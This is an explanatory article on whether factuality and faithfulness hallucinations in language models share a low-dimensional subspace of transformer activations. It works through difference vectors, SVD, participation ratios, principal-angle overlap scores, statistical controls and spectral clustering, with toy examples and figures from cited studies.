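# Do different kinds of hallucination share a low-dimensional subspace in transformer activations, and can spectral clustering show it?

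## Hallucination types, activations and what it means to share a subspace

A large language model continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Some of its output sounds plausible but has no support in the world or in the document that the user supplied. Researchers call such output a hallucination. Most large language models are transformers, networks that turn a text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and revise them layer by layer. Researchers have looked in these activations for signs that an answer is false.

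False claims about the world and misreadings of a document are different kinds of hallucination, and each may go with its own pattern in a model's activations. The question is whether these patterns lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, a small part of the space of activations, or in separate ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) made the claim of a shared subspace prominent in *Two Birds with One Stone*, with a method named SPACE. The method appeared at the NeurIPS conference under the title *One SPACE to Rule Them All*. They name spectral clustering, which groups items by their pairwise similarities, as one of the tools for finding the subspace.

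### Factuality and faithfulness

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) set out the usual division of hallucinations, into factuality and faithfulness, in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. A factuality hallucination conflicts with verifiable facts about the world or asserts something that no source can verify. In their example, a model credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell invented. A faithfulness hallucination departs from what the user supplied. In their example, a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the mountain ranges of central Africa. The summary can be checked against the passage alone, while checking the Edison answer requires an outside source. Huang and colleagues also classify answers that ignore the instruction or contradict themselves as unfaithful.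 A more recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), keeps the same two classes.

The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some earlier writers took the source document itself as the "fact", which makes factuality and faithfulness the same thing. The survey reserves "fact" for world knowledge, which is now the common usage. Under this definition, an answer can be faithful without being factual, or factual without being faithful. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Can Huang, 2026) gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office and a question about who holds it today. An answer that copies the name is faithful to the passage but false, while one that gives the newer name is true but not supported by the passage.

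Two familiar kinds of error don't fit neatly into either class. The first comes from a false-premise prompt, where the mistake is already in the user's text. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) uses the opening "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe,". A continuation that accepts this premise agrees with the prompt but is factually wrong, and one that corrects it contradicts the prompt. The second kind is a confabulated entity, something that does not exist, such as the "Krasnov Effect in quantum mechanics" in another of the paper's prompts. A description of the effect is a factual fabrication, and it would also be unfaithful in a summary of a physics article that never mentions it.

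These two kinds also behaved differently in Akarlar's experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Akarlar drew 20 continuations of each prompt. Of the 14 false-premise prompts, 13 produced at least two correct and two hallucinated continuations. Only 8 of the 22 prompts about invented entities did so, and 9 produced only hallucinations. Akarlar takes this to suggest different internal regimes, but output counts from one model cannot establish that alone.

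Other researchers sort hallucinations by whether the model holds the relevant fact. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) rephrase a question, vary the instruction and change the sampling settings to see whether any version brings out the right answer. If one does, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does, they call it a confabulation, a word Akarlar uses differently. *HACK* (2025) draws a similar line and tests it with steering, adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. Steering should help when the knowledge is present and do little when it is absent, and the results across models matched this prediction. So the factuality class alone may contain two mechanisms, and a subspace estimated from a mixed set of factual errors will be a mixture too.

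### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The list has the same length throughout a given model, with 1,536 numbers in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 8,192 in the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer and one token position.

Each layer changes the vector by adding to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update in one line:

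$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^{l}$ comes from the attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and $f_i^{l}$ comes from the feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Each layer adds to the old vector instead of overwriting it, so a later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns this vector into a score for every possible next token.

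The attention term is itself a sum over the attention block's many heads, which work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector of each available token by a matrix to get a much shorter vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. It then averages these short vectors, giving more weight to tokens that better match the current one. Another matrix brings the average back to full length, and the block adds the result to the residual stream. An attention head output is the vector that one head computes before this addition. Several methods for reducing hallucination work on these outputs. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), for example, describes a procedure (ITI) that shifts the activations of a subset of heads along truth-related vectors in those heads.

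### Directions, subspaces and probes

No single coordinate of the residual stream is special. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, which can lie at any angle to the coordinate axes. A vector of length one describes a direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a plausible example from a task about sentences with two names, in which a yes-or-no feature such as "don't attend to the first name" could correspond to one direction in the stream.

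Suppose a toy model's activations have three numbers each, and one activation is $h = (2, 1, 3)$. Theditection $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ has length one. The dot product $h \cdot u = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 + 3 \times 0 = 2$ measures how far $h$ extends along $u$. The projection of $h$ onto $u$ is therefore $2u = (1.2, 1.6, 0)$. The remainder, $h - 2u = (0.8, -0.6, 3)$, is perpendicular to $u$.

A linear subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by adding multiples of a few directions. The directions $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ span the floor of the toy space, a two-dimensional subspace, and the projection of $h$ onto the floor is $(2, 1, 0)$. In general, if the columns of a matrix $B$ are $k$ mutually perpendicular directions of length one, the projection of $h$ onto their span is $BB^{\top}h$. "Low-dimensional" means that $k$ is small compared with the number of entries in the activation,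 say 5 against 1,536.

A linear probe is a classifier that computes $w \cdot h + b$ for an activation $h$ and predicts "hallucinated" when the result is positive. Training on labelled activations sets the vector $w$ and the number $b$. With $w = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $b = -1$, the activation above scores 1, so the probe labels it "hallucinated". The activation $(2, 1, 9)$ gets the same score, because a change perpendicular to $w$ doesn't affect it.

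An accurate probe has found a direction that correlates with the label in its test data, but that direction may not represent the property the probe is named after. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an example from earlier work, in which a "truth direction" learned only from affirmative statements mixes a general truth direction with one that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. Adding negated statements to the training set separates the two.

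### Four meanings of "shared"

The claim that two types of hallucination share something in the activations can mean at least four things. The weakest is that they share a location, so the same layers or attention heads carry both signals and probes for either type succeed there. A stronger claim is that they share a direction, so the direction that separates factuality hallucinations from truthful answers also separates unfaithful answers from faithful ones. When each signal spans several directions, a looser version of this claim is that the two subspaces overlap, coinciding in some dimensions but not in others. The fourth possibility is a common cause, where one internal variable produces both types and changing it changes both.

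Two types of hallucination can be detectable at the same attention head without sharing a direction there. Suppose one head in the toy model outputs three numbers. A difference vector is the activation for a hallucinated answer minus the activation for a truthful answer to the same prompt. At this head, let the difference vector be $(1, 0, 0)$ for factuality and $(0, 1, 0)$ for faithfulness. A probe for each type works perfectly at this head, so a researcher who ranks heads by probe accuracy will put it on both lists. Yet the factuality probe uses only the first number and is useless for faithfulness. Something close to this happens in trained networks. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on artificial sequences with several independent hidden factors, which the networks represent in orthogonal (mutually perpendicular) subspaces. A single head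 could still contribute to the computation for more than one factor. These are controlled settings, so they show that the arrangement is possible but not how common it is in language models.

In the same toy head, a probe trained on both types together could learn $w = (1, 1, 0)$. It would detect both types, because each difference vector scores 1, even though the two vectors are perpendicular. Success on pooled data is therefore weaker evidence of a shared direction than transfer, where a probe trained on one type works on the other without retraining.

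Subspaces can overlap without a common cause. Suppose the first number in the toy space is large when the model lacks a fact, the second is large when it neglects the passage, and the third tracks how specific the answer is. Suppose also that the hallucinated answers in both datasets happen to contain more exact names and dates than the truthful ones. Factuality hallucinations then vary within the plane of the first and third axes, and faithfulness hallucinations within the plane of the second and third, so the planes share the third axis. If the typical difference vectors are $(1, 0, 2)$ and $(0, 1, 2)$, the cosine of the angle between them is $4/5$, and a probe for one type will transfer to the other. Setting the third number to zero may make the answers vaguer, but it won't supply the missing fact or make the model use the passage, because the shared axis was only correlated with the errors.

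The example's second weakness is that any two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space share at least a line, while two random planes through the origin of a 1,536-dimensional space almost never do. A measured overlap therefore means little unless it is compared with the overlap expected by chance.

Researchers have to intervene on the activations to establish a common cause, and the intervention may not have the effect that the geometry suggests. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found directions that separate true from false across many domains, but steering along such a general direction slightly worsened the model's answers.

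### Why the answer matters

Methods that reduce one type of hallucination can increase the other. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied several factuality methods to Llama-2 chat models. They asked the models questions with altered facts in the prompt, such as that the official language of the United States is German, and counted an answer as correct if it followed from those facts. TruthX, a method that edits activations, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 37.6% to 54.2% on one measure of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. But the model's accuracy on the altered-fact questions, with ten worked examples in the prompt, fell from 81.3% to 32.7%. With ITI, accuracy on these questions fell to 67.5%, and the TruthfulQA score did not improve (37.0%).

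Part of this fall occurs because the test rewards agreement with false text, so a model that relies more on its memory must score lower. But the loss also affects users who supply a document newer than the model's training data, because they need the model to rely on the document instead of its memory.

If both types have a common cause, one detector might flag both and one edit might reduce both. If their causes are separate, each needs its own remedy, and the remedy for one may harm the other. Even with a common cause, one edit may not reduce both, because a subspace contains every vector together with its negative, and the two types may lie in opposite directions. Suppose the internal variable is the balance between memory and prompt. Too much weight on memory gives unfaithful answers, and too much weight on the prompt gives false answers whenever the prompt is wrong. Both types then depend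 on a single variable, but shifting it in either direction reduces one type and increases the other. Bi and colleagues' account of their results is consistent with this example, since the scores of tokens for the memorised answer rose under the factuality methods and those for the new answer fell. Can Huang likewise warns that a large geometric overlap between two behaviours does not determine the size or symmetry of their interaction.

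Wang and colleagues are more hopeful. They say the two types "share overlapping subspaces" and call this "an opportunity for concurrent mitigation". But overlap alone is not enough for one edit to reduce both types. The shared part must also affect the model's answers, and changing it must raise or lower the rates of both types together.

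## Estimating a hallucination subspace and measuring overlap

To compare the subspaces of two hallucination types, a researcher must first estimate each one from a limited set of answers. Estimating a subspace takes several steps, and a different choice at any step can change the result.

Many of the published measurements come from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Their best-studied error is object hallucination, in which the model mentions something the image doesn't show. This counts as a faithfulness error because the image is part of the user's input. The steps are the same for a text-only model.

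### From paired answers to difference vectors

Researchers usually start with matched pairs of answers to the same prompt, one hallucinated and one truthful. The activations for both answers carry information about the same topic, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of it. Ali, Zoabi and Wolf (2025), in *Suppressing VLM Hallucinations with Spectral Representation Filtering*, took their pairs from LURE, a captioning dataset in which each image has a hallucinated caption generated by a model and a truthful caption that people have verified.

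Other researchers compare groups of answers instead of pairs. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave five models 1,000 questions each from POPE, a test that asks whether a named object appears in an image. They used its adversarial version, which asks about absent objects that often accompany the ones shown. They subtracted the average activation for the correct answers from the activation for each hallucinated answer. The two groups involve different images, so much of the variation between images remains after the subtraction.

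The researcher also has to choose which token's activations to use. Liu and colleagues used the last token, where the model is about to answer yes or no. Ali and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a caption, which weakens the effect of a local error. If one invented word changes the activation at one token out of 50, the average moves by only a fiftieth of that change, whereas a difference in writing style affects every token. Ali and colleagues also gave the model ready-made captions, and its activations on a false one may differ from those it computes while making its own mistake.

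Researchers mostly choose the layer by trial. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of estimate to study refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user claims) in text models. They focused on the eighth layer from the output, where they found the strongest overlap between subspaces. Searching for the layer with the highest overlap raises the best score even when the true overlap is the same in every layer, so a fair estimate of chance overlap has to include the same search.

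With these choices made, the difference vector for pair $i$ is

$$d_i = x_i^{+} - x_i^{-}$$

with $+$ for the hallucinated answer and $-$ for the truthful one.

### The mean direction and the spread around it

The mean direction is the average of the difference vectors, which equals the mean activation for hallucinated answers minus the mean for truthful ones. Because it is a single vector, it always spans one dimension. Any further dimensions in a hallucination subspace must come from variation between pairs.

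A toy model with three-number activations has four pairs of hallucinated and truthful answers, whose difference vectors are $(3, 1, 0)$, $(3, -1, 0)$, $(3, 0, 1)$ and $(3, 0, -1)$. Their mean is $(3, 0, 0)$. Every hallucinated answer lies three units further along the first axis than its truthful partner. The differences along the other two axes vary across pairs and average to zero.

The researcher extracts the directions with singular value decomposition (SVD), stacking the $N$ difference vectors as the rows of a matrix $D$ and factorising it as $D = USV^{\top}$. The first column of $V$ is the direction along which the rows have the largest total squared projection. Each later column is the direction with the largest total among those perpendicular to the earlier columns. If $s_j$ is the $j$-th singular value, the average squared projection along direction $j$ is $\lambda_j = s_j^2/N$.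 Papers usually call $\lambda_j$ a variance, even when the mean has not been subtracted.

If the mean is not subtracted, the toy pairs have variances of 9, 0.5 and 0.5 along the three axes, and the leading direction is the mean direction. Subtracting the mean first, which statisticians call centring, changes the variances to 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The best two-dimensional subspace is now the plane of the second and third axes, which is perpendicular to the only direction in which hallucinated and truthful answers consistently differ. Sharma and colleagues centre their difference vectors, while Ali and colleagues do not, so the two procedures can select different subspaces from the same data.

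The uncentred calculation has another property, which bears on everything built on it. Ali and colleagues compute the matrix

$$\Sigma_H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i d_i^{\top}$$

and take its eigenvectors, which are the same directions that SVD gives. Exchanging the hallucinated and the truthful caption in one pair turns $d_i$ into $-d_i$, but the product $d_i d_i^{\top}$ stays the same. Someone could swap the labels in half of the pairs at random and get exactly the same directions and variances. The information about which caption was false enters only through the mean. The remaining directions describe how two captions of one image differ, and that includes differences in length, vocabulary and level of detail. They may also have to do with hallucination, but the calculation alone cannot establish it.

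### Choosing the rank

The rank $k$ is the number of directions the researcher keeps. *Nullu* (2024), an early example of the approach, estimated a "HalluSpace" from prepared pairs by SVD and removed its leading directions from the model's weights. The edit multiplies the weights by $I - V_kV_k^{\top}$, where the columns of $V_k$ are these directions. This removes them completely and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged.

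*Nullu* also proposes a test of whether this subspace represents hallucination. If it does, difference vectors from test samples where few hallucinations remain after the edit should have larger components in HalluSpace than random vectors do. The test is useful because it uses new samples. However, a random vector has almost no component in any small subspace of a space with thousands of dimensions, so vectors that reflect ordinary differences in wording could also pass.

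Ali and colleagues avoid a sharp cutoff with Spectral Representation Filtering, which multiplies the part of the weights along direction $j$ by $1/(1+\alpha\lambda_j)$. This shrinks high-variance directions strongly and leaves low-variance ones nearly unchanged. They propose setting $\alpha = 9/\lambda_1$, so that the leading direction keeps a tenth of its strength and $\alpha$ depends only on the model's own spectrum. In the experiments, though, they set $\alpha$ to 70 on two benchmarks and 6 on the other two, so the effective rank of the edit varied by benchmark.

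The edits did reduce hallucination. On a captioning test called CHAIR, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mention an absent object fell from 19.5% to 15.5%, and MiniGPT-4's fell from 28.1% to 17.8%. With *Nullu*'s edit, the same comparison gave 20.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and 25.7% for MiniGPT-4. Ali and colleagues don't compare their filter with one that damps an equal number of other high-variance directions, so the improvement doesn't show that these particular directions are the source of the errors.

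Their further experiments on A-OKVQA, a set of image questions requiring outside knowledge, are harder to interpret than they suggest. The unedited LLaVA-1.5 answered 72.49% correctly and the filtered model 75.46%. Subtracting the mean difference vector from the activations gave only 72.75%, and they conclude that the mean direction is not enough. But subtracting a constant vector shifts every activation by the same amount and leaves the spread along that direction unchanged. Deleting the mean direction by projection would have been a closer comparison.

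They also report 75.28% for a version that uses SVD instead of the covariance matrix, and credit the 0.18-point difference to the covariance matrix's richer structure. But both calculations give the same directions, so the difference must come from how strongly each version damps them or from some other detail of the set-up.

The results by layer are also puzzling. Ali and colleagues place the hallucination directions mainly in the deeper layers, and filtering layers 16 to 32 gave the full gain. But filtering only layers 16 to 24 gave 72.58%, and only layers 24 to 32 gave 72.49%, no better than the unedited model. Filtering layers 8 to 16 did better than either, at 72.84%.

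A researcher can also choose the rank by removing subspaces of different ranks and comparing the effects. Sharma and colleagues did this for categories of request that models refuse, such as harmful requests and requests for copyrighted material. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, they removed a category's subspace and measured the change in the log-probability difference between refusing and complying. Removing one direction changed this difference by 2.1 on the category itself and by 1.2 on the others. Removing two directions changed it by 4.3 and 3.8, and removing three changed it by 4.2 and 5.1. They chose rank 2 as a compromise, although rank 1 was the most selective. The best rank by this method therefore depends on whether one wants a strong edit or a specific one, and it need not match the number of dimensions the behaviour occupies.

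### The participation ratio and the measured spectra

The participation ratio condenses a list of variances into an effective number of dimensions:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a participation ratio of $6^2/(16+1+1) = 36/18 = 2.0$. The ratio would be 1 if all the variance lay along one direction and 3 if the three variances were equal. Centring raises the participation ratio of the four toy pairs from about 1.2 to 2.0.

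If one direction accounts for half the variance, the participation ratio cannot exceed 4, however many directions share the other half. A low ratio can therefore occur even with a long tail of weaker directions.

Ali and colleagues plot the spectra of $\Sigma_H$ for LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2. All three spectra have a few large variances followed by a long, decaying tail. They argue that random noise would produce a flat spectrum, and conclude that hallucinations occupy low-dimensional, structured subspaces.

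Liu and colleagues measured individual attention and feed-forward blocks, choosing those that affected the output more when the model hallucinated than when it answered correctly. The table shows their averages over these blocks.

| Model | Blocks measured | Participation ratio | Variance along leading direction | Directions needed for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 6 | 2.40 | 68.8% | 7.8 |
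| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12 | 3.07 | 63.4% | 12.5 |
| InternVL3-14B | 16 | 3.16 | 64.3% | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 20 | 4.85 | 56.4% | 31.9 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 30 | 6.78 | 45.2% | 28.6 |

By these figures, the signal has more than one dimension but far fewer than the full activation space. In Llama-3.2-Vision, its effective dimensionality is about 5, but it takes 32 directions to cover 90% of the variance. "Low-dimensional" could therefore mean 5 or 32 dimensions, depending on the measure.

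Truthful answers alone might give similar values. Let $\mu_h$ and $\mu_t$ be the mean activations for hallucinated and correct answers, and let $C_h$ be the covariance of the $n$ hallucinated answers around their own mean. The matrix behind the table then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i-\mu_t)(x_i-\mu_t)^{\top} = C_h + (\mu_h-\mu_t)(\mu_h-\mu_t)^{\top}$$

The last term contains the difference between the classes and has one dimension. The other dimensions come from $C_h$, the spread of hallucinated answers among themselves. If correct answers have a similar spread, a participation ratio of 5 mostly describes how that block responds to POPE questions in general.

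Liu and colleagues do not report the calculation for correct answers. They also leave out the blocks that support correct, image-based answers because, they say, the spread there reflects differences between images. The same objection applies to the blocks they kept, because subtracting a class mean does not remove those differences there either.

Comparison with flat noise is an easy test to pass, because ordinary activations are nothing like flat noise. At the hallucination rates Liu and colleagues report, each model produced at most about 160 hallucinated answers. If 130 activations were pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, their participation ratio would be about 126, so values between 2 and 7 rule that out.

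Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, recorded the residual streams of six language models during simple word tasks, such as giving antonyms or naming a country's capital. In spaces of around 5,000 dimensions, 30 directions accounted for 40% to 90% of the variance. They pooled all layers and tokens, so the percentages would differ at a single layer. Still, a few dominant directions are normal even in tasks unrelated to hallucination.

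Variance is also a poor guide to how much a direction affects the model's answer. Lee and Vijayan chose six of their 30 high-variance directions, the three that best fitted a simple vector-algebra account of the task and the three that fitted it worst, and perturbed the activations along each set by equal amounts. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and task, the best-fitting directions changed the answer in 70% to 100% of trials. The worst-fitting ones changed it in 25% or fewer. Since some high-variance directions had little influence, low-variance directions may have a lot. This gives reason to doubt Liu and colleagues' view that the leading direction's share of the variance limits what an edit to one direction can achieve.

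### Principal angles and the overlap score

Once each type of hallucination has a subspace, we can compare two subspaces using principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest one between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, until the smaller subspace has no directions left.

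The angles are easy to compute. Let the columns of $A$ and $B$ be perpendicular directions of length one that span the two subspaces. The singular values of $A^{\top}B$ are the cosines of the principal angles. The overlap score is the mean of their squares:

$$\mathrm{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i$$

where $k$ is the dimension of the smaller subspace. The score does not depend on which directions the researcher picks to span each subspace.

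As an example, let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ be the three axes of the toy space. Compare the plane spanned by $e_1$ and $e_2$ with the plane spanned by $e_1$ and $0.5e_2 + 0.87e_3$. Then

$$A^{\top}B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cosines are 1 and 0.5, so the angles are 0° and 60°. The 0° angle means the planes share one direction. The score is $(1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625$.

Two planes in a larger space with both principal angles at about 38° would also score 0.625, although they share no direction. Only the first arrangement has a shared axis along which a single edit could affect both types of hallucination. Any report of the score should therefore include the individual angles.

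The dimensions of the two subspaces also matter. A line inside a ten-dimensional subspace scores 1, even though nine dimensions of the larger subspace have no counterpart in the line. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Arithmetic in the Wild* for a similar measure, which they apply to the subspaces that Llama-3.1-8B uses in sums about months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They average the cosines instead of the squared cosines. The two planes in the example score 0.75 on that measure, so scores from papers with different conventions are not directly comparable.

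### What unrelated subspaces would score

The chance level is the expected overlap score of two random $k$-dimensional subspaces, which is $k/d$ in a $d$-dimensional space. A random unit vector has an expected squared component of $1/d$ along any fixed direction, because its $d$ squared components add up to 1 and have equal expectations. Its expected squared projection onto a fixed $k$-dimensional subspace is the sum of $k$ such components, or $k/d$. The overlap score averages this quantity over $k$ directions, which leaves the expectation unchanged. If the two subspaces have different dimensions, the larger dimension replaces $k$.

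For two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the chance level is $10/4096$, or about 0.0024. The plain cosines would average about 0.04. Feucht and colleagues estimated their own baseline by drawing 1,000 pairs of random subspaces. Sharma and colleagues ran a similar simulation for two-dimensional subspaces and found overlaps between 0.0005 and 0.0008, consistent with the formula.

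These baselines assume that an unrelated subspace could point anywhere, but SVD selects directions with high variance. If activations vary mainly within 30 dimensions, and both estimated subspaces lie in them, the relevant chance level is $10/30$, or about 0.33. With 300 such dimensions it would be 0.033. An observed score of 0.3 is slightly below the chance level for 30 dimensions, even though it is more than 100 times the chance level for the whole space.

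The participation ratio gives a rough chance level for individual vectors. If two unrelated difference vectors come from distributions with the same spectrum and the same directions, the expected squared cosine between them is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}}$$

Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a chance level of 0.5, compared with 0.33 for equal variances in three dimensions. As the participation ratio rises from 2.4 to 6.8, the chance level falls from about 0.42 to 0.15. Concentrating the variance in fewer directions therefore makes a subspace look lower-dimensional and also makes accidental overlap more likely.

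More data will not solve this problem. If factuality pairs and faithfulness pairs both vary mostly in wording, and hallucination affects the activations only slightly, noise will hide the common wording pattern when there are few pairs. With thousands of pairs, SVD will recover the same leading wording directions from both datasets, and the overlap score will approach 1. The score would be precise and reproducible, but it would measure how answers differ in style.

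### Controls

The most familiar control is to shuffle the "hallucinated" and "truthful" labels many times, repeat the whole analysis each time, and check how often the shuffled data score as high as the real data. For unpaired designs like that of Liu and colleagues, shuffling gives the spectrum of an arbitrary group of answers, which is close to the missing comparison with correct answers alone. For paired designs without centring, swapping the labels within pairs leaves $\Sigma_H$ unchanged, so shuffling can test only the mean direction.

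Any search run on the real data must also be run on the shuffled data. Lee and Vijayan tested whether the position of an answer word along a direction was a linear function of the positions of the question word and the separator before the answer. They searched all layers and 30 directions for the three best fits, with both real and shuffled answers. The best fits explained 65% to 99% of the variation with real answers and 1% to 2% with shuffled answers. If they had searched only the real data, part of this gap could have come from the search.

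Paired designs lack a control for differences in wording, which paraphrases can provide. Two truthful answers with the same content but different wording give a difference vector that contains no hallucination. Many such pairs, processed with the same steps, layer, token, rank and number of pairs, give a paraphrase subspace. If the factuality subspace overlaps with this subspace as much as with the faithfulness subspace, the overlap between the two hallucination types needs no explanation specific to hallucination. The researcher can also remove the paraphrase directions from the factuality and faithfulness difference vectors and measure the overlap again.

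Truthful and hallucinated examples first need to be matched for length and format, because both can correlate with the label. In LURE, a model generated the hallucinated captions and people verified the truthful ones. Ali and colleagues show two-dimensional maps in which the activations for the two kinds of caption form separate clusters. Human editing could also produce these clusters if it made the truthful captions shorter or plainer.

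POPE has a similar problem, which affects every hallucinated answer in Liu and colleagues' study. Each one is a wrong "yes", so the activations at the last token may reflect the coming "yes" as well as the error. Comparing wrong "yes" answers with correct "yes" answers would separate the two.

To deal with this kind of problem, Sharma and colleagues find the two directions that correlate most strongly with the model's preference for refusing or complying, and remove them before measuring overlap. This lowered the average overlap between request categories from 0.83 to 0.67 in Llama-3-8B, but raised it slightly in Gemma-2-9B, from 0.25 to 0.27, and in Mistral-7B, from 0.30 to 0.33. A shared decision signal had inflated the overlap in Llama-3-8B and made little difference in the other two models. For hallucination, the equivalent step would be to remove the directions that predict a "yes",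 a long answer or a confident tone.

The two hallucination types also need separate truthful answers. If a researcher subtracts the same truthful activation $t$ from the activations $a$ for a factuality error and $b$ for a faithfulness error, then $a - t$ and $b - t$ both contain $-t$, which makes them more similar. Even when $a$, $b$ and $t$ are unrelated vectors of equal length in a high-dimensional space, the cosine between the differences is about 0.5.

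Bootstrap resampling measures how well the data determine each subspace. The researcher resamples the original pairs with replacement, estimates the subspace again and computes its overlap with other estimates of the same subspace. Sharma and colleagues did this with rank-2 subspaces for their request categories, using 60 of the 100 requests in each category for fitting. The average overlap between estimates was 0.69 in Llama-3-8B, 0.40 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 in Mistral-7B. They call the subspaces stable because these values are at least 700 times the random baseline.

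The bootstrap values look less reassuring when compared with the overlap between different categories (0.67, 0.27 and 0.33 in the same models). In Mistral-7B, two estimates of one category's subspace agree no better than the subspaces of two different categories. The categories may share a subspace, or 60 pairs may be too few to locate any category's subspace. The comparison is approximate because the bootstrap values come from one layer and the overlaps between categories are averages over twelve.

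Bootstrap samples also make the estimate look more reliable than it is, because each contains about 63% of the original pairs on average, so any two share many pairs. Splitting the pairs into separate halves is a stricter test. The overlap between the subspaces estimated from two halves of the factuality data gives a realistic ceiling for the overlap between factuality and faithfulness, and the paraphrase subspace gives a floor. If the halves score 0.4 and the paraphrases 0.3, a score of 0.35 between the types would be weak evidence either way. With 0.9 for the halves and 0.1 for the paraphrases, a score of 0.5 would be good evidence that the types share some directions and differ in others.

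## How spectral clustering works and what it can show about subspaces

To compute an overlap score, the researcher first sorts the pairs into factuality and faithfulness, then compares the subspaces of the two types. Clustering groups the difference vectors by similarity without using these labels, and the researcher then checks which types each group contains. A group that contains both types may be a sign that they share directions.

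Subspace clustering is for researchers who don't know which class each data point belongs to. Soltanolkotabi, Elhamifar and Candès (2013), in *Robust subspace clustering*, give the example of gene measurements from cancer cells, where each tumour type may span its own subspace. A researcher who knew the types would estimate one subspace for each. Hallucination pairs come with labels, so clustering adds something only if the labels divide the data in the wrong places. They may well do so, because the factuality class includes both errors a model could have avoided and errors where it lacks the fact, which Kim and colleagues distinguish.

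### From similarities to groups

Spectral clustering needs one number for each pair of items, a similarity that is never negative. These numbers form the affinity matrix $W$. We can picture the items as points in a network and the entry $w_{ij}$ as the strength of the link between items $i$ and $j$. The degree of an item is the total strength of its links, $d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$. With the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, the graph Laplacian is

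$$L = D - W$$

The Laplacian is useful because of an identity that von Luxburg proves in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007). Give each item $i$ a number $f_i$, and collect the numbers in a vector $f$. Then

$$f^{\top}Lf = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2$$

This sum is small when strongly linked items have similar numbers. It is zero when all items have the same number, so the smallest eigenvalue of $L$ is always 0, whether or not the items form groups. If the items fall into $k$ groups with no links between groups, the sum is still zero when each group has its own constant value, and $L$ has exactly $k$ eigenvalues equal to 0. Weak links between the groups raise all but one of these eigenvalues slightly above 0, and their eigenvectors stay nearly constant within each group.

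The algorithm computes the eigenvectors of the $k$ smallest eigenvalues and sets them side by side as columns. The $k$ numbers in row $i$ are the new coordinates of item $i$. Items from one group lie close together in these coordinates. The last step is k-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

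Ng, Jordan and Weiss, in *On Spectral Clustering*, explain that k-means separates two groups by a straight boundary halfway between their centres, so it cuts through two concentric rings instead of separating them. In the eigenvector coordinates, each ring becomes a tight cluster that k-means can easily separate from the other. Their version of the algorithm divides each $w_{ij}$ by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, takes the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, and scales each row of coordinates to length one. These are also the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of the identity matrix minus that matrix.

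This last matrix is a normalised Laplacian. Von Luxburg recommends normalised versions because the plain Laplacian can split off single items as clusters. The choice matters most when some items have much higher degrees than others.

### Six difference directions

Suppose a researcher has six difference vectors, three from factuality pairs and three from faithfulness pairs. The affinity is 0.8 between vectors of the same type and $c$ between vectors of different types, with no self-links. Every vector then has degree $1.6 + 3c$.

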